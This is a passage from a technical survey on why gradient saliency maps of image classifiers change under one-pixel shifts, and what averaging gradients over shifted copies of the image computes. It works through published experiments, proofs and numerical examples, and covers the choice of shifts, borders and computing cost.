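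The averages for attribution methods in these networks were less extreme. On CINIC-10, a set that includes ImageNet photographs, the networks trained on the STL-10 photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 with integrated gradients, 0.85 with DeepLift and 0.81 with Gradient Shap. Two maps with a cosine of 0.87 still differ considerably, since even the best rescaling of one leaves about a quarter of the other's squared strength unexplained. The averages also include the untransformed image, which raises the scores of deterministic methods because they always give that image the same map.

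Crabbé and van der Schaar again used cosine similarity to compare the class probabilities before and after each transformation, which is a rather insensitive measure of invariance in predictions. If a transformation raises a two-class model's probability for one class from 0.99 to 0.999, the cosine similarity between the two outputs is 0.99996, even though the gap between the class scores grows from 4.6 to 6.9. The scores of some networks that looked almost invariant may therefore have changed noticeably.

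Crabbé and van der Schaar warn against assuming that map stability falls in proportion to prediction stability. They also caution that a method with stable maps on an exactly invariant model may lose that stability on an approximately invariant one. This fits the sine wave calculation, which shows that a nearly invariant model can have unstable gradients but does not have to.

Testing a map's stability under small changes in pixel values is a poor substitute for testing it under shifts. For the heartbeat network trained on shifted data, Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the cosine score with the largest change in a map when each input value could change by up to 0.02. Inputs with more sensitive maps tended to have lower scores under shifts, but the correlations for the five methods were only −0.23 to −0.62.

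### Missing measurements on ImageNet classifiers

Few published experiments directly measure the plain gradient under one-pixel shifts in ImageNet classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar's shift experiments used small networks, and Muzellec and colleagues' frequency analysis did not shift the image. *COSE* (2023) proposes a metric for the consistency and sensitivity of saliency maps and examines Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. Grad-CAM weights feature maps deep in the network, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the image, so neither gives a pixel-by-pixel gradient.

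A direct test would record the class score and the gradient for each shift, then compare the gradients with and without their signs. If sampling grids explain the changes in the maps, then away from the borders the gradients should agree better after a shift of 8 pixels than after a shift of 7, and best after a multiple of the network's total stride. If agreement only fell with distance, the grids would be a poor explanation. Without such results, there is no reliable figure for how much the gradient map of a typical ImageNet classifier changes when the image moves by one pixel.

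### How far predictions move

A saliency map should change if a shift changes what the model's prediction depends on. Measuring how predictions change under shifts therefore indicates how often an unstable map might reflect such a change.

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss tested whether one-pixel shifts change the predictions of classifiers of the time, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cut a random square from each photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and repeated this after moving the square diagonally by one pixel. The predicted class changed for about 5 to 14 percent of images, depending on the network. In another test, they shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. The predicted class changed for 11 to 29 percent of images.

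The difference comes largely from how closely the picture resembles the training images. Azulay and Weiss measured this by comparing each image's internal features in the network with those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical images, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, predictions almost never changed. For the least typical, the chance of a change approached 30 percent, even in the crop test, which resembles the way the networks were trained. They conclude that training on shifted crops makes a network tolerate shifts of images similar to those in the training set, rather than shifts in general.

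A gradient depends on how the score responds to any small change in a pixel, including changes that never occur in photographs. Training can make a network score a photograph and its shifted copy alike without making the two scores respond alike when, for example, a faint checkerboard is added to each image.

Where a network becomes tolerant of shifts may also matter. Myburgh, Mouton and Davel (2021), in *Tracking Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained small networks with three convolutional and three max pooling layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared the networks' responses to each image under 441 shifts of up to 10 pixels in each direction. The shift was still visible in the last feature maps, and the fully connected layers removed much of it. This is partly expected, since convolutions are meant to move their feature maps with the image. But the similar outputs therefore came from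 different patterns of activity, and the gradient passes back through those patterns.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the prediction tests on newer networks. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and moved a 224-pixel crop within it, as if a camera had turned slightly. They compared the predicted labels and also the network's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the class scores. They used this representation to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether a one-pixel shift changed which picture was found.

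| Network | Label unchanged | Most similar picture unchanged | Most similar picture unchanged under the worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a large newer convolutional network | 97.9% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels | 97.6% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
| Michaeli and colleagues' alias-free network | 99.1% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

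The first two columns of results are for random one-pixel shifts, which changed ResNet50's label about once in 18 cases and the picture retrieved as most similar about once in four. The network's internal response can therefore change considerably even when the label stays the same. Some changes in the gradient map may reflect these internal changes, although the retrieval test does not show whether the network has started to rely on a different part of the picture.

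### Networks with better tolerance of shifts

If the instability comes from the network, a better network might remove it without any correction to the map. Zhang's blurred downsampling was an early attempt at this. Zhang measured how often a ResNet50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet image the same label. Progressively stronger blurs raised this rate by 0.8, 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points, and accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Doubling the number of layers raised the rate of matching labels by only 0.6 points.

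The blur should help the gradient too. Suppose a layer blurs a row with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, then keeps every other value, and a gradient of 1 arrives at each kept value. Each kept position receives ½, and each skipped position receives ¼ from each of its two neighbours, also ½ in total. The gradient is therefore uniform, whereas subsampling without the blur would give 1, 0, 1, 0.

But Zhang left the first strided convolution in the ResNets unchanged, because running it at full resolution would have taken too much computation. This layer is the closest to the pixels, so any two-pixel alternation it adds to the gradient appears directly in the saliency map. A network can therefore predict labels more consistently under shifts without producing a smoother or more stable map.

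When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on unfamiliar images (small pictures against a background), one-pixel shifts still changed the predicted label in about 15 percent of cases. They attribute this to the ReLUs, which can reintroduce fine detail after the blur.

Michaeli and colleagues' alias-free network is guaranteed to give the same output after any cyclic shift, so by the chain rule its gradient map moves exactly with the image. Shifman and Weiss measured its accuracy at 74.9 percent, compared with 76.7 for ResNet50 and 83.5 for ConvNeXt-L. The guarantee does not cover ordinary shifts, in which new pixels enter the frame. For about 10 percent of images, the worst one-pixel shift of this kind still changed which picture was most similar.

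Shifman and Weiss propose a different solution that needs no retraining. Their method scores every possible crop of an image with a fixed rule and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, an image's most similar picture stayed the same under random one-pixel shifts 98.0 percent of the time, up from 84.8 percent without the method. Accuracy fell from 84.1 to 82.7 percent.

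Whenever the rule selects the same crop, the gradient within it is also identical and moves exactly with the picture. One version of the rule multiplies each crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers, so it uses no information about the object. It stabilizes the map by always choosing the same alignment between the picture and the sampling grid. The map still contains whatever pattern that alignment produces, so its stability is not evidence that it identifies the pixels behind the prediction.

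### Training for consistent evidence

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (July 2026), Jiao, Chen and colleagues tried to change which parts of an image a network relies on. They argue that training a network to produce matching gradient maps may improve the maps without making the network base its decisions on matching evidence. They therefore use LIMA, a search method that shows the network parts of an image and records its output.

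The method divides the image into 16 regions. The search starts with a black image and repeatedly adds the region that most improves a combined score. The score is higher for regions that support the predicted class on their own, give a confident prediction and leave little evidence behind when removed. The search stops when the visible regions alone give the predicted class a probability of 0.7.

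The network then receives a transformed copy of the image, such as its mirror image. At each step, a penalty applies unless the region corresponding to the original choice scores sufficiently higher than every other remaining region. A second penalty applies if the corresponding regions together do not reach the required probability. Training combines these penalties with the usual classification loss, but only for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently from a small area.

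Jiao and colleagues tested map stability on two vision transformers, using 100 ImageNet classes and horizontal mirror images. They measured stability as the area shared by the two sets of selected regions, divided by their combined area. Their method raised this score from 0.14 to 0.27 for the smaller transformer, ViT-B/16, and from 0.15 to 0.23 for the larger, ViT-L/16. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points in both. With two earlier methods that train for consistent gradient-based maps, the score stayed at 0.13 to 0.15.

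Part of the improvement may come from the regions getting smaller. The score includes a penalty when the two sets together cover more than two thirds of the image. In ViT-B/16, the selected area shrank from 55 percent of the image to between 24 and 37 percent, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Shrinking two randomly placed regions by the same amount would also raise the score substantially, from about 0.08 to about 0.14 to 0.23, assuming average-sized overlaps.

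The same transformer improved from 0.45 to 0.68 in the insertion test and from 0.14 to 0.05 in the deletion test, where lower is better. But both tests used LIMA's search and two of the quantities that the training had optimized. Scores with Grad-ECLIP, an independent gradient-based method, changed much less. The share of its maps that passed the pointing game fell from 86.6 to 86.4 percent, and the share of importance inside the object's box rose from 74.0 to 75.0 percent.

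For convolutional networks, Jiao and colleagues report accuracy but not map stability. Their translation test takes ten crops of 224 by 224 pixels from a larger image, so the shifts are much larger than one pixel. Training raised ResNet50's accuracy on these crops from 72.58 to 72.61 percent and lowered that of ConvNeXt-B, a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L, from 78.07 to 77.94 percent.

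## What does averaging shifted-back gradients compute?

Zhang's blur and the alias-free network change the classifier itself. Shift averaging leaves the classifier alone and combines its gradients from several positions of the same image:

1. Choose N shifts. For example, 0 or 1 pixel to the right combined with 0 or 1 pixel down gives four.
2. Shift the image by each s in turn to get the copy T_s x.
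3. Run the network on the copy and compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the copy's pixels, using the same class for every copy.
4. Move this gradient back with T_s^-1, so that each derivative returns to the pixel it belongs to.
5. Average the N gradients pixel by pixel, keeping their signs.

As a formula,

M(x) = (1/N) Σ_s T_s^-1 ∇f(T_s x).

Wróbel and colleagues use an average of this form in DAVE, but they modify the gradient and use rotations, mirror images and noise as well as shifts.

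### The average is the gradient of another score

For cyclic shifts, M is exactly the gradient of the class score averaged over the shifted copies:

F(x) = (1/N) Σ_s f(T_s x).

To see why, follow one pixel. Suppose the shift takes pixel i to position j. Changing pixel i in the original then changes the value at position j of the copy by the same amount and leaves the rest of the copy alone. The derivative of the copy's score with respect to pixel i is therefore the copy's gradient at j, and step 4 moves that number back to i. In matrix terms, T_s has a single 1 in every row and column, so its transpose is its inverse, and the chain rule gives

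∇[f(T_s x)] = T_s^T ∇f(T_s x) = T_s^-1 ∇f(T_s x).

The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so M(x) = ∇F(x).

The proof requires only that f have a gradient at each shifted copy, not that f be invariant. M is therefore the correct gradient of F for any such network, but F may differ from f.

F is the score of a classifier that processes the image in N positions and averages the results. This is a form of test-time augmentation, which combines the predictions for several altered copies of an image. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, describe test-time augmentation as common in medical imaging. If a system averages its class scores over exactly the shifts used for the map, M is the exact gradient of its output. If the system processes only the original image, M is still the gradient of F,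 which is a different function from the system's output.

### The stride and max pooling examples

The stride-2 kernel from Herdt and colleagues gave a derivative of −1 at one pixel in every window and +1 at the other three. Over the four shifts in step 1, each pixel occupies each of the four places in a window once. Its derivatives are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so M is 0.5 everywhere and the checkerboard disappears. Raising a pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1 in three copies and lowers it by 0.1 in the fourth, so F rises by 0.05.

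For the max pooling row (3, 2.9, 0.1, 0), the gradient was (1, 0, 1, 0) in the original position. Shifting the row by one pixel and then shifting the gradient back gave (1, 1, 0, 0). The average of the two is (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The value 2.9 now gets some importance, but the same amount as the value 0.1.

For this row, the network's score is f = 3.1, while F is the mean of 3.1 and 5.9, which is 4.5. Multiplying the original gradient by the input gives contributions that add up to f (3 + 0.1 = 3.1). Multiplying the averaged gradient by the input gives contributions that add up to F (3 + 1.45 + 0.05 = 4.5), so the averaged map accounts for F rather than the network's score for this row.

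In both examples, F is what the layer would compute without its stride, apart from a constant factor. The convolution at stride 1 had a derivative of 2 at every pixel, and a quarter of that is 0.5. Max pooling at stride 1 gives 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 3, which add up to 9, or twice F. The same relation holds for a deep network with wrapped borders that ends with an average over positions and a linear layer. Averaging its score over every alignment between the image and the sampling grids gives the same result as computing all its feature maps at full resolution, with the later kernels spread out so that their inputs stay the same distance apart. ResNets end this way, but they pad with zeros, so the relation is only approximate for them.

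### When averaging changes nothing, and when it blurs

If the gradient shifts exactly with the image, every shifted-back gradient equals the original, so averaging the gradients from N runs of the network gives the same map as a single run.

At the other extreme, the gradient stays fixed to the sampling grid. It is the same list of numbers g in the frame however the image moves, as happens when f is a weighted sum of the pixels. Moving it back by s gives pixel p the value that g has at position p + s, so

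M_p = (1/N) Σ_s g_(p+s).

Averaging the shifted-back gradients blurs the original map. With shifts of −1, 0 and 1, each value becomes the mean of itself and its two neighbours. In this case, running the network once and blurring the resulting map would produce the same map with less computation.

Real networks lie between these extremes. As a simple illustration, suppose that one part of the gradient moves with the image and another part alternates with the grid:

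```
part that moves with the image          0   0   4   0   0   0
part fixed to the grid                  1  -1   1  -1   1  -1

gradient in the original position       1  -1   5  -1   1  -1
gradient after a shift, moved back     -1   1   3   1  -1   1
average of the two gradients            0   0   4   0   0   0
```

The average removes the alternation and leaves the 4 on its own pixel. Averaging each value in the original gradient with its right-hand neighbour would also remove the alternation, but it would spread the 4 over two pixels.

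The gradient of a trained network does not split cleanly into a part that moves with the image and a part that stays in place. In max pooling, for instance, the grid determines which values are compared and the image determines which of them is largest, so the gradient does not simply follow either one.

### When averaging erases a real dependence

Let f be the sum of a row's even-numbered pixels minus the sum of its odd-numbered pixels, counting from 0. Its gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1, …). The row (1, 0, 1, 0) has a score of 2, and a one-pixel cyclic shift turns it into (0, 1, 0, 1), which has a score of −2. The scores before and after the shift cancel for every row of even length, so F is always zero and M is zero at every pixel.

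The averaged map then marks no pixel as important, although the score depends on all of them. Averaging has erased the same alternating pattern that it removed as unwanted in the previous example. It removes any pattern that cancels over the chosen shifts, whether that pattern is an accident of the sampling grid or a dependence that decides the score.

Averaging can preserve the gradient of a network that responds to fine stripes. If the score is the absolute value of the same difference, it is 2 in both positions and its gradient moves with the image, so averaging the shifted-back gradients leaves it intact. Whether the stripes survive averaging therefore depends on whether the response changes with their position, not on how fine they are.

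More generally, the score f is the sum of F and a remainder, f − F. When the average includes all cyclic shifts, F is the same in every position and the remainder averages to zero over positions. M keeps the gradient of F and discards the gradient of the remainder, even if the remainder decided the prediction for the unshifted image. Kayhan and van Gemert's networks are an extreme case. They distinguished a photograph in the top-left corner of a black square from the same photograph in the bottom-right corner. The two pictures are cyclic shifts of each other, so F gives them the same score, and its gradient cannot show how the network distinguishes them.

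Averaging already requires the network's output for every copy, so one can compare f(x) with F(x) and check whether the predicted class is the same for all copies. A large gap or a change of class means the map describes a classifier noticeably different from f. A small gap is only weak reassurance, because nearly equal scores can still have very different gradients.

### Averaging over a whole group of shifts

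The cyclic shifts of an image form a group, meaning that the set contains the inverse of each shift and the result of performing any two in a row. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 cyclic shifts, including the shift by zero. The Reynolds operator averages over every member of a group with equal weights, and Wróbel and colleagues base their method on it.

Averaging over the whole group makes any map move exactly with the image. To check this, shift the image by t, compute M and move the result back:

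T_t^-1 M(T_t x) = (1/N) Σ_s T_(s+t)^-1 ∇f(T_(s+t) x) = M(x).

The last step holds because, as s runs through all the cyclic shifts, s + t also takes each shift exactly once. Averaging turns any saliency method into one whose maps move with the image, and it leaves a method that already has this property unchanged. Averaging a second time therefore changes nothing, so the operation is a projection.

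The argument fails if the average covers only a restricted range of shifts. If the average includes only the shifts 0 and 1, then moving the image by 1 replaces them with 1 and 2, and the map can change. Applying the average twice gives the shifts 0, 1 and 2 with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, which is a different average. Wróbel and colleagues use only transformations close to the original position, so they call their operator "Reynolds-inspired" and do not claim an exact projection.

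The remaining instability is easy to work out. Take K consecutive shifts in one direction, from 0 to K − 1, and move the image by one pixel. The old and new averages share all but one of their K terms, so the map changes by

(1/K) [T_K^-1 ∇f(T_K x) − ∇f(x)].

With 8 shifts, the change is an eighth of the difference between the shifted-back gradients at positions 0 and 8. If the network has wrapped borders, a final average over positions and a total stride of 8, those two gradients are equal and the change is zero. Averaging over a restricted range of shifts can therefore give an exactly equivariant map for such a network if the range covers each alignment with the grid once. This average is still not a projection for saliency maps in general, because it relies on this particular gradient repeating every 8 pixels.

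Wróbel and colleagues also prove a bound for their average. If every transformation preserves the size of a map, then

‖W_eq‖ ≤ ‖W‖,

where W is the original attribution method, W_eq is its average and ‖·‖ measures overall size. They also show that averaging preserves exactly any part that moves with the image. The bound rules out an increase but does not guarantee a reduction. Averaging over shifts of 0, 8 and 16 pixels, for example, would leave a fixed pattern that repeats every 8 pixels completely unchanged.

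The bound also concerns the size of the method over all positions of an image, so a single map can still grow. In Azulay and Weiss's ReLU example, the gradient was zero at every pixel before the shift and formed a broad bump after it. The average of the two is half the bump, which is larger than the original map. This growth may be desirable, since the average highlights a bright spot that the gradient missed, but it means averaging does more than remove unwanted patterns.

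DAVE averages the "effective transformation", which Wróbel and colleagues compute by holding a transformer's attention weights, normalization statistics and activation gates constant during the backward pass. This generally differs from the transformer's input gradient, so the average is not the gradient of F. In a classifier made of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, small changes to the image almost never switch a gate, so holding the gates constant still gives the input gradient and the proof for F applies.

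Crabbé and van der Schaar reach the same kind of average by a different argument. They prove that averaging any explanation over the whole symmetry group makes it invariant, and they apply this to explanations that list the concepts present in an input, such as a feature of a heartbeat. These lists have no pixel positions, so nothing needs to be shifted back. Crabbé and van der Schaar add that enforcing invariance only makes sense if the model itself is invariant. One reason is that if f depends on position, the averaged explanation belongs to F, a different model that does not depend on position.

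### An ancestor in signal processing

The same procedure appeared in signal processing long before saliency maps. *Translation-Invariant De-Noising* (Coifman and Donoho, 1995) used it to correct a denoising method that splits a signal into wavelets, short waves placed on a fixed grid, and shrinks or discards the weak ones. The method leaves false ripples near sudden jumps, and their size depends on where the jump falls on the grid. With the simplest wavelets, a jump exactly halfway along the signal causes almost no ripples, while one about a third of the way along causes large ones.

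Coifman and Donoho shift the signal, remove the noise, shift the result back and average over many shifts, which Coifman named cycle spinning. They first considered searching for a single best shift, but concluded that this usually fails because the best shift for one jump in the signal may be the worst for another. The same objection applies to a saliency map computed at one well-chosen shift, since an image contains many edges.

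They tested four artificial signals of 2,048 values with added noise. For a signal of flat blocks, the error fell from 42.7 without averaging to 40.3 with 16 shifts and 38.3 with all 2,048. For a smooth wave with two jumps, the error was 13.1 without averaging, 12.8 with 16 shifts and 12.9 with all 2,048. With the simplest wavelets and a rule that discards weak ones, averaging over all shifts cut the error for the blocks from 12.8 to 7.7.

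Averaging can also increase the error when a signal happens to be aligned with the method's grid. Coifman and Donoho tried a version that shifts a signal's frequency instead of its position. Averaging cut the error from 8.2 to 5.2 for a sine wave whose frequency did not fit the method's frequency grid, but raised it from 1.1 to 4.5 for one that fitted the grid exactly.

Their mathematics includes an example closely related to the blurring case. Replacing each block of values with its mean turns a sloping line into a staircase whose steps line up with the grid. Averaging this operation over all shifts gives a blur with triangular weights, which keeps the line straight except near its ends.

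scikit-image's *Shift-invariant wavelet denoising* still teaches cycle spinning for images. But the success of the method in denoising does not carry over automatically to saliency maps. Coifman and Donoho knew the clean signals, so they could measure whether averaging brought the result closer to the truth. There is no known correct saliency map to play the same role.

### Which shifts to use

The range of shifts should depend on the network's total stride. Averaging over consecutive shifts blurs the earlier 8-pixel pattern from three stride-2 layers (1, 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4) as follows:

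| Consecutive shifts in each direction | Smallest and largest average along a row | Largest divided by smallest in two dimensions | Copies of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 and 4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 and 3.75 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 8 | 3.375 throughout | 1 | 64 |
| 9 | 3.11 and 3.56 | 1.3 | 81 |

Two shifts in each direction remove most of the pattern, and eight remove all of it. Nine do worse than eight because they include one alignment twice. A symmetric range, such as −4 to 4, always contains an odd number of shifts, so it cannot weight all alignments of an even-stride grid equally unless the endpoints get half weight.

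With wrapped borders, any set of shifts that contains each alignment equally often removes a fixed pattern completely, even if the shifts are not consecutive. Shifts by multiples of the total stride all have the same alignment, so they add computation without benefit. For a ResNet with a total stride of 32, covering every alignment takes 1,024 copies. Four copies cover the alignments with the first stride-2 layer, which causes the finest alternation, but only partly remove the effects of the coarser grids.

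A wider range also has drawbacks. It includes images that differ more from the original, so F may differ more from f, and any part of the gradient that stays fixed in the frame becomes more blurred. DAVE shifts images by up to a tenth of their width and height, which is 22 pixels for a 224-pixel image. This exceeds the 16-pixel width of the patches into which its transformers divide the image, so the range includes every alignment with the patch grid.

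### How many shifts, and whether to choose them at random

Using every possible shift usually takes too much computation. For denoising, MathWorks' *Translation Invariant Wavelet Denoising with Cycle Spinning* notes that a small subset gives good results in practice. One way to choose a subset is to draw shifts at random.

The error of a random sample falls with the square root of its size, so halving the error takes four times as many copies. Binder and colleagues study this for noise and colour changes, using an inequality that also covers independently drawn shifts. If a pixel's derivative always lies within a range of width r, then

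m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

copies are enough to bring its average within t of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. In the stride example the derivatives lie between −1 and 1, so r = 2. An error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability would need 738 copies. The formula is cautious because it has to cover the worst case, and for real networks the range r is hard to know, since it grows with the size of the weights.

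Four well-chosen shifts give the exact answer of 0.5 in this example. Four random shifts give that answer at any particular pixel only 42 percent of the time, and with 50 random shifts the typical error is about 0.12. Pixels in the same place within their windows share the same error, so the errors form a faint checkerboard instead of random specks. Choosing shifts systematically is better when the network's strides are known.

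Wróbel and colleagues use 50 random samples because using more did not improve their test scores. They also report that after about 100 samples, each new sample changes the average very little. This is a lenient measure of convergence. The 100th sample moves the average by only a hundredth of the difference between the new map and the old average, but the remaining error is typically still a tenth of the variation between single maps.

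### Borders

Cyclic shifts simplify the proof, but they join opposite edges of the image. In a photograph, this can create a sharp line that the network may respond to. A uniform border around the object avoids this line, but not the effects of zero padding inside the network.

An alternative is to fill the gap behind the shifted image with zeros and lose the pixels that leave the frame. M is still the gradient of F if one assigns zero to each lost pixel when shifting the gradient back, but the map then fades towards the edges. With shifts of −1, 0 and 1, a pixel in the outermost column is missing from one copy in three, so it gets only two thirds of the importance it would otherwise have. Dividing each pixel's summed gradient by the number of copies in which the pixel appears removes the fading, but the map is then no longer the gradient of F.

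When a larger photograph is available, one can move the cropping window instead. Each copy has real content on all sides, and its gradient is moved back by placing it at the crop's position in the larger photograph. For 224-pixel crops from a 256-pixel image, the central 192 by 192 pixels appear in every crop, so the fading affects only the area outside them.

### Shifts by part of a pixel

A shift by half a pixel requires interpolation, which computes new pixel values from neighbouring ones. Linear interpolation replaces each pixel with the mean of two adjacent pixels, so it turns the row 1, 0, 1, 0 into ½, ½, ½, ½, and no later shift can recover the original row. Shifting by half a pixel and then back blurs an image with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

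For cyclic shifts with linear interpolation, M remains the exact gradient of F, because the transpose of a half-pixel shift is a half-pixel shift in the other direction. But F is now the average score of slightly blurred copies, and shifting each gradient back blurs it in the same way. A single half-pixel shift turns a gradient of 1, 0, 1, 0 into ½ everywhere, before any averaging over shifts. Experiments with sub-pixel shifts therefore need a comparison with interpolation alone.

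Small rotations, which DAVE includes up to 20 degrees in either direction, have the same problem. The bound assumes that each transformation preserves the size of a map, which whole-pixel cyclic shifts and mirror images do exactly. Rotations do so only approximately, because they need interpolation and push the corners of the image out of the frame.

### Signed or absolute values

The proof that M is the gradient of F requires signed values. Sarpong and Commey note that SmoothGrad's signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, but its average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. This is because the mean of absolute values generally differs from the absolute value of the mean, which is also true when averaging over shifts.

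Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative values from cancelling. In the example with a 4 on one pixel and an alternating pattern around it, this gives (1, 1, 4, 1, 1, 1), so the alternating pattern becomes a uniform background. In the example where averaging erased everything, it gives 1 at every pixel. This correctly shows that every pixel matters, but hides the opposite effects of neighbouring pixels.

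Both versions become equivariant when the average covers all cyclic shifts, so stability is no reason to prefer either. To get an unsigned map that still describes F, one can average the signed gradients and then take absolute values.

For gradient times input, one can multiply within each shifted copy, move the products back and average them, or average the shifted-back gradients and multiply once by the original image. With whole-pixel cyclic shifts, both methods give the same map because each derivative stays with its own pixel value. With interpolation or added noise, the pixel values differ between copies, so the two methods give different maps.

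### Computing cost

Averaging over N shifts takes N forward and N backward passes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) uses this kind of averaging as an optional step in another attribution method. Averaging over 50 shifted copies raised that method's time per image on a vision transformer from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds. The plain gradient took 0.02 seconds on the same network, so averaging it over 50 copies should take about one second. Using 256 copies, one for each alignment with the transformer's patch grid, should take about five.

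Much of the computation is the same for different shifts of an input. In denoising, Coifman and Donoho used this overlap to average over all n shifts of a signal in a number of steps proportional to n log n, by storing each intermediate result once and reusing it. A convolutional network with wrapped borders can reuse results in a similar way. It has only four different alignments to compute after its first stride-2 layer, 16 after the second, and the full 1,024 only after the fifth. Computing each feature map once per alignment avoids running the computationally heavy early layers 1,024 times, but it requires rewriting the network, whereas the simple procedure works with any classifier that provides gradients.

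## What have methods that average over shifts achieved?

Some published methods average over shifts inside the network, at each layer that reduces resolution. Others shift the whole image and combine the resulting maps. Most of both kinds also change the gradient in other ways, so a better test score alone does not show that the averaging helped.

### Averaging at each strided layer

Herdt and colleagues wanted gradient-based maps of a network's hidden layers, because maps at the pixels looked noisy and maps of the last convolutional layer lacked detail. A checkerboard from the strided convolutions dominated the hidden-layer maps. They tried three ways to remove it:

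- The *backward version* leaves the network's predictions alone. At each strided convolution, it makes four copies of the gradient on its way back, moves them by 0 or 1 position down and across (with wrapped edges), and passes on their mean.
- The *forward version* changes the network itself. Each strided convolution processes four copies of its input, moved in the same way, and outputs the mean of the four results.
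- The *bilinear replacement* substitutes two three-by-three convolutions of stride 1 for each strided convolution, with a bilinear reduction in resolution between them. Herdt and colleagues trained these for ten epochs to reproduce the output of the original layer and kept the rest of the network frozen.

All three leave the first strided convolution unchanged, because the hidden layers come after it.

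A layer that reads only every second value, like the one-pixel kernels in ResNet shortcuts, turns the row (5, 1, 5, 1) into (5, 5) if its weight is 1. If the gradient at each output is 1, the gradient for the row is (1, 0, 1, 0). The backward version changes this to (½, ½, ½, ½), although the layer still does not read the second and fourth values. The forward version averages the outputs (5, 5) and (1, 1) to get (3, 3). Its gradient is also ½ everywhere, which is correct here because the layer now uses all four values. But the later layers, which were trained on 5s, now receive 3s.

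A convolution is linear, so averaging its output over four moved inputs gives the same result as blurring the input with a two-by-two average first. The forward version therefore blurs before subsampling, as Zhang's networks do. Zhang trained the networks with the blur in place, whereas Herdt and colleagues added it to finished networks, which lowered their accuracy on ImageNet:

| Network | Original | Forward version | Bilinear replacement |
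|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 73.29% | 53.25% | 73.12% |
| ResNet50 | 76.15% | 73.00% | 76.05% |
| ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes | 57.89% | 56.10% | 57.86% |

The predicted probabilities also changed. In ResNet34, the changes summed over all classes averaged 0.96 out of a possible 2 with the forward version, and 0.10 with the bilinear replacement.

ResNet34's 20-point loss occurred with the forward version, which gives the later layers averaged features that were absent from training. Averaging over shifts of the whole image need not cause a similar loss, because every copy passes through the unmodified network.

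### Smoother maps with worse deletion scores

Herdt and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, using hidden-layer maps enlarged to the size of the image. They also measured total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring values in a map, so a smoother map has a lower value. These are the average changes for DeepLift maps, relative to the original network:

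| Correction | Total variation | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear replacement | −10.5% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward version | −13.9% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward version | −17.2% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

The insertion and deletion figures cover the three ImageNet networks, and the total variation figures also include a tumour detector. The smoother the maps, the worse they did in both the insertion and deletion tests.

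The percentages make the deletion changes look larger than they are, because deletion scores are small. The best DeepLift maps of the two ordinary ResNets scored about 0.7 for insertion and 0.045 for deletion. At scores of that size, the backward version would improve insertion by about 0.006 and worsen deletion by about 0.007, so the two changes would nearly cancel. The forward version would worsen insertion by about 0.05 and deletion by about 0.02.

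Herdt and colleagues suggest that the deletion scores are worse because the original network may rely on fewer pixels, while the bilinear replacement relies on them more evenly. Strided convolutions make some pixels count more than others, so deleting a few top-ranked pixels would hurt the original more.

They offer this explanation for the bilinear replacement, which is a different network from the original. The explanation is more of a problem for the backward version, which leaves the network unchanged. If that network does depend on some positions more than on their neighbours, the averaged map hides the difference, just as (½, ½, ½, ½) hides that the layer uses only two of the four values. The worse deletion score would then reflect a real loss of information about the network. Herdt and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, for example by measuring how many pixels each network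 needs.

Results for the plain gradient were also mixed. Across all layers and versions, its best deletion scores came from the unmodified networks (0.081 for ResNet34 and 0.071 for ResNet50), while its best insertion scores came from the forward version in ResNet34 (0.559) and the backward version in ResNet50 (0.531). Each score is the best of many combinations, so small differences between versions could be due to chance. Grad-CAM, which needs no such correction, had higher insertion scores (0.648 and 0.684) but worse deletion scores (0.127 and 0.147).

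The maps depended on what the networks had learned. When Herdt and colleagues replaced the weights of a ResNet34 with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output, the scores of its DeepLift maps generally got worse.

The corrections smoothed the gradient maps most in the tumour detector, a ResNet18 trained on tissue images. The backward version cut the total variation of the detector's maps by 27.2 percent, compared with 13.2 percent for ResNet50. The detector's original maps had a checkerboard pattern. With the bilinear replacement, maps of an early stage outlined cell nuclei and maps of the next stage filled them in. This makes the maps easier to read, as Herdt and colleagues intended.

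They recommend trying the backward version first because it needs no training, then training a bilinear replacement if the hidden-layer maps prove useful. The results are only indirect evidence about pixel-level maps. The corrections address strided convolutions but not max pooling, and the tests never compare an image's map with that of a shifted copy.

### Shifting the image to refine a coarse map

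*Jitter-CAM* (Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, 2021) also used whole-image shifts, but to try to improve the spatial resolution of class activation maps, such as those of Grad-CAM. These maps combine the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. For a 224-pixel image and a total stride of 32, the map has only 7 by 7 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the image.

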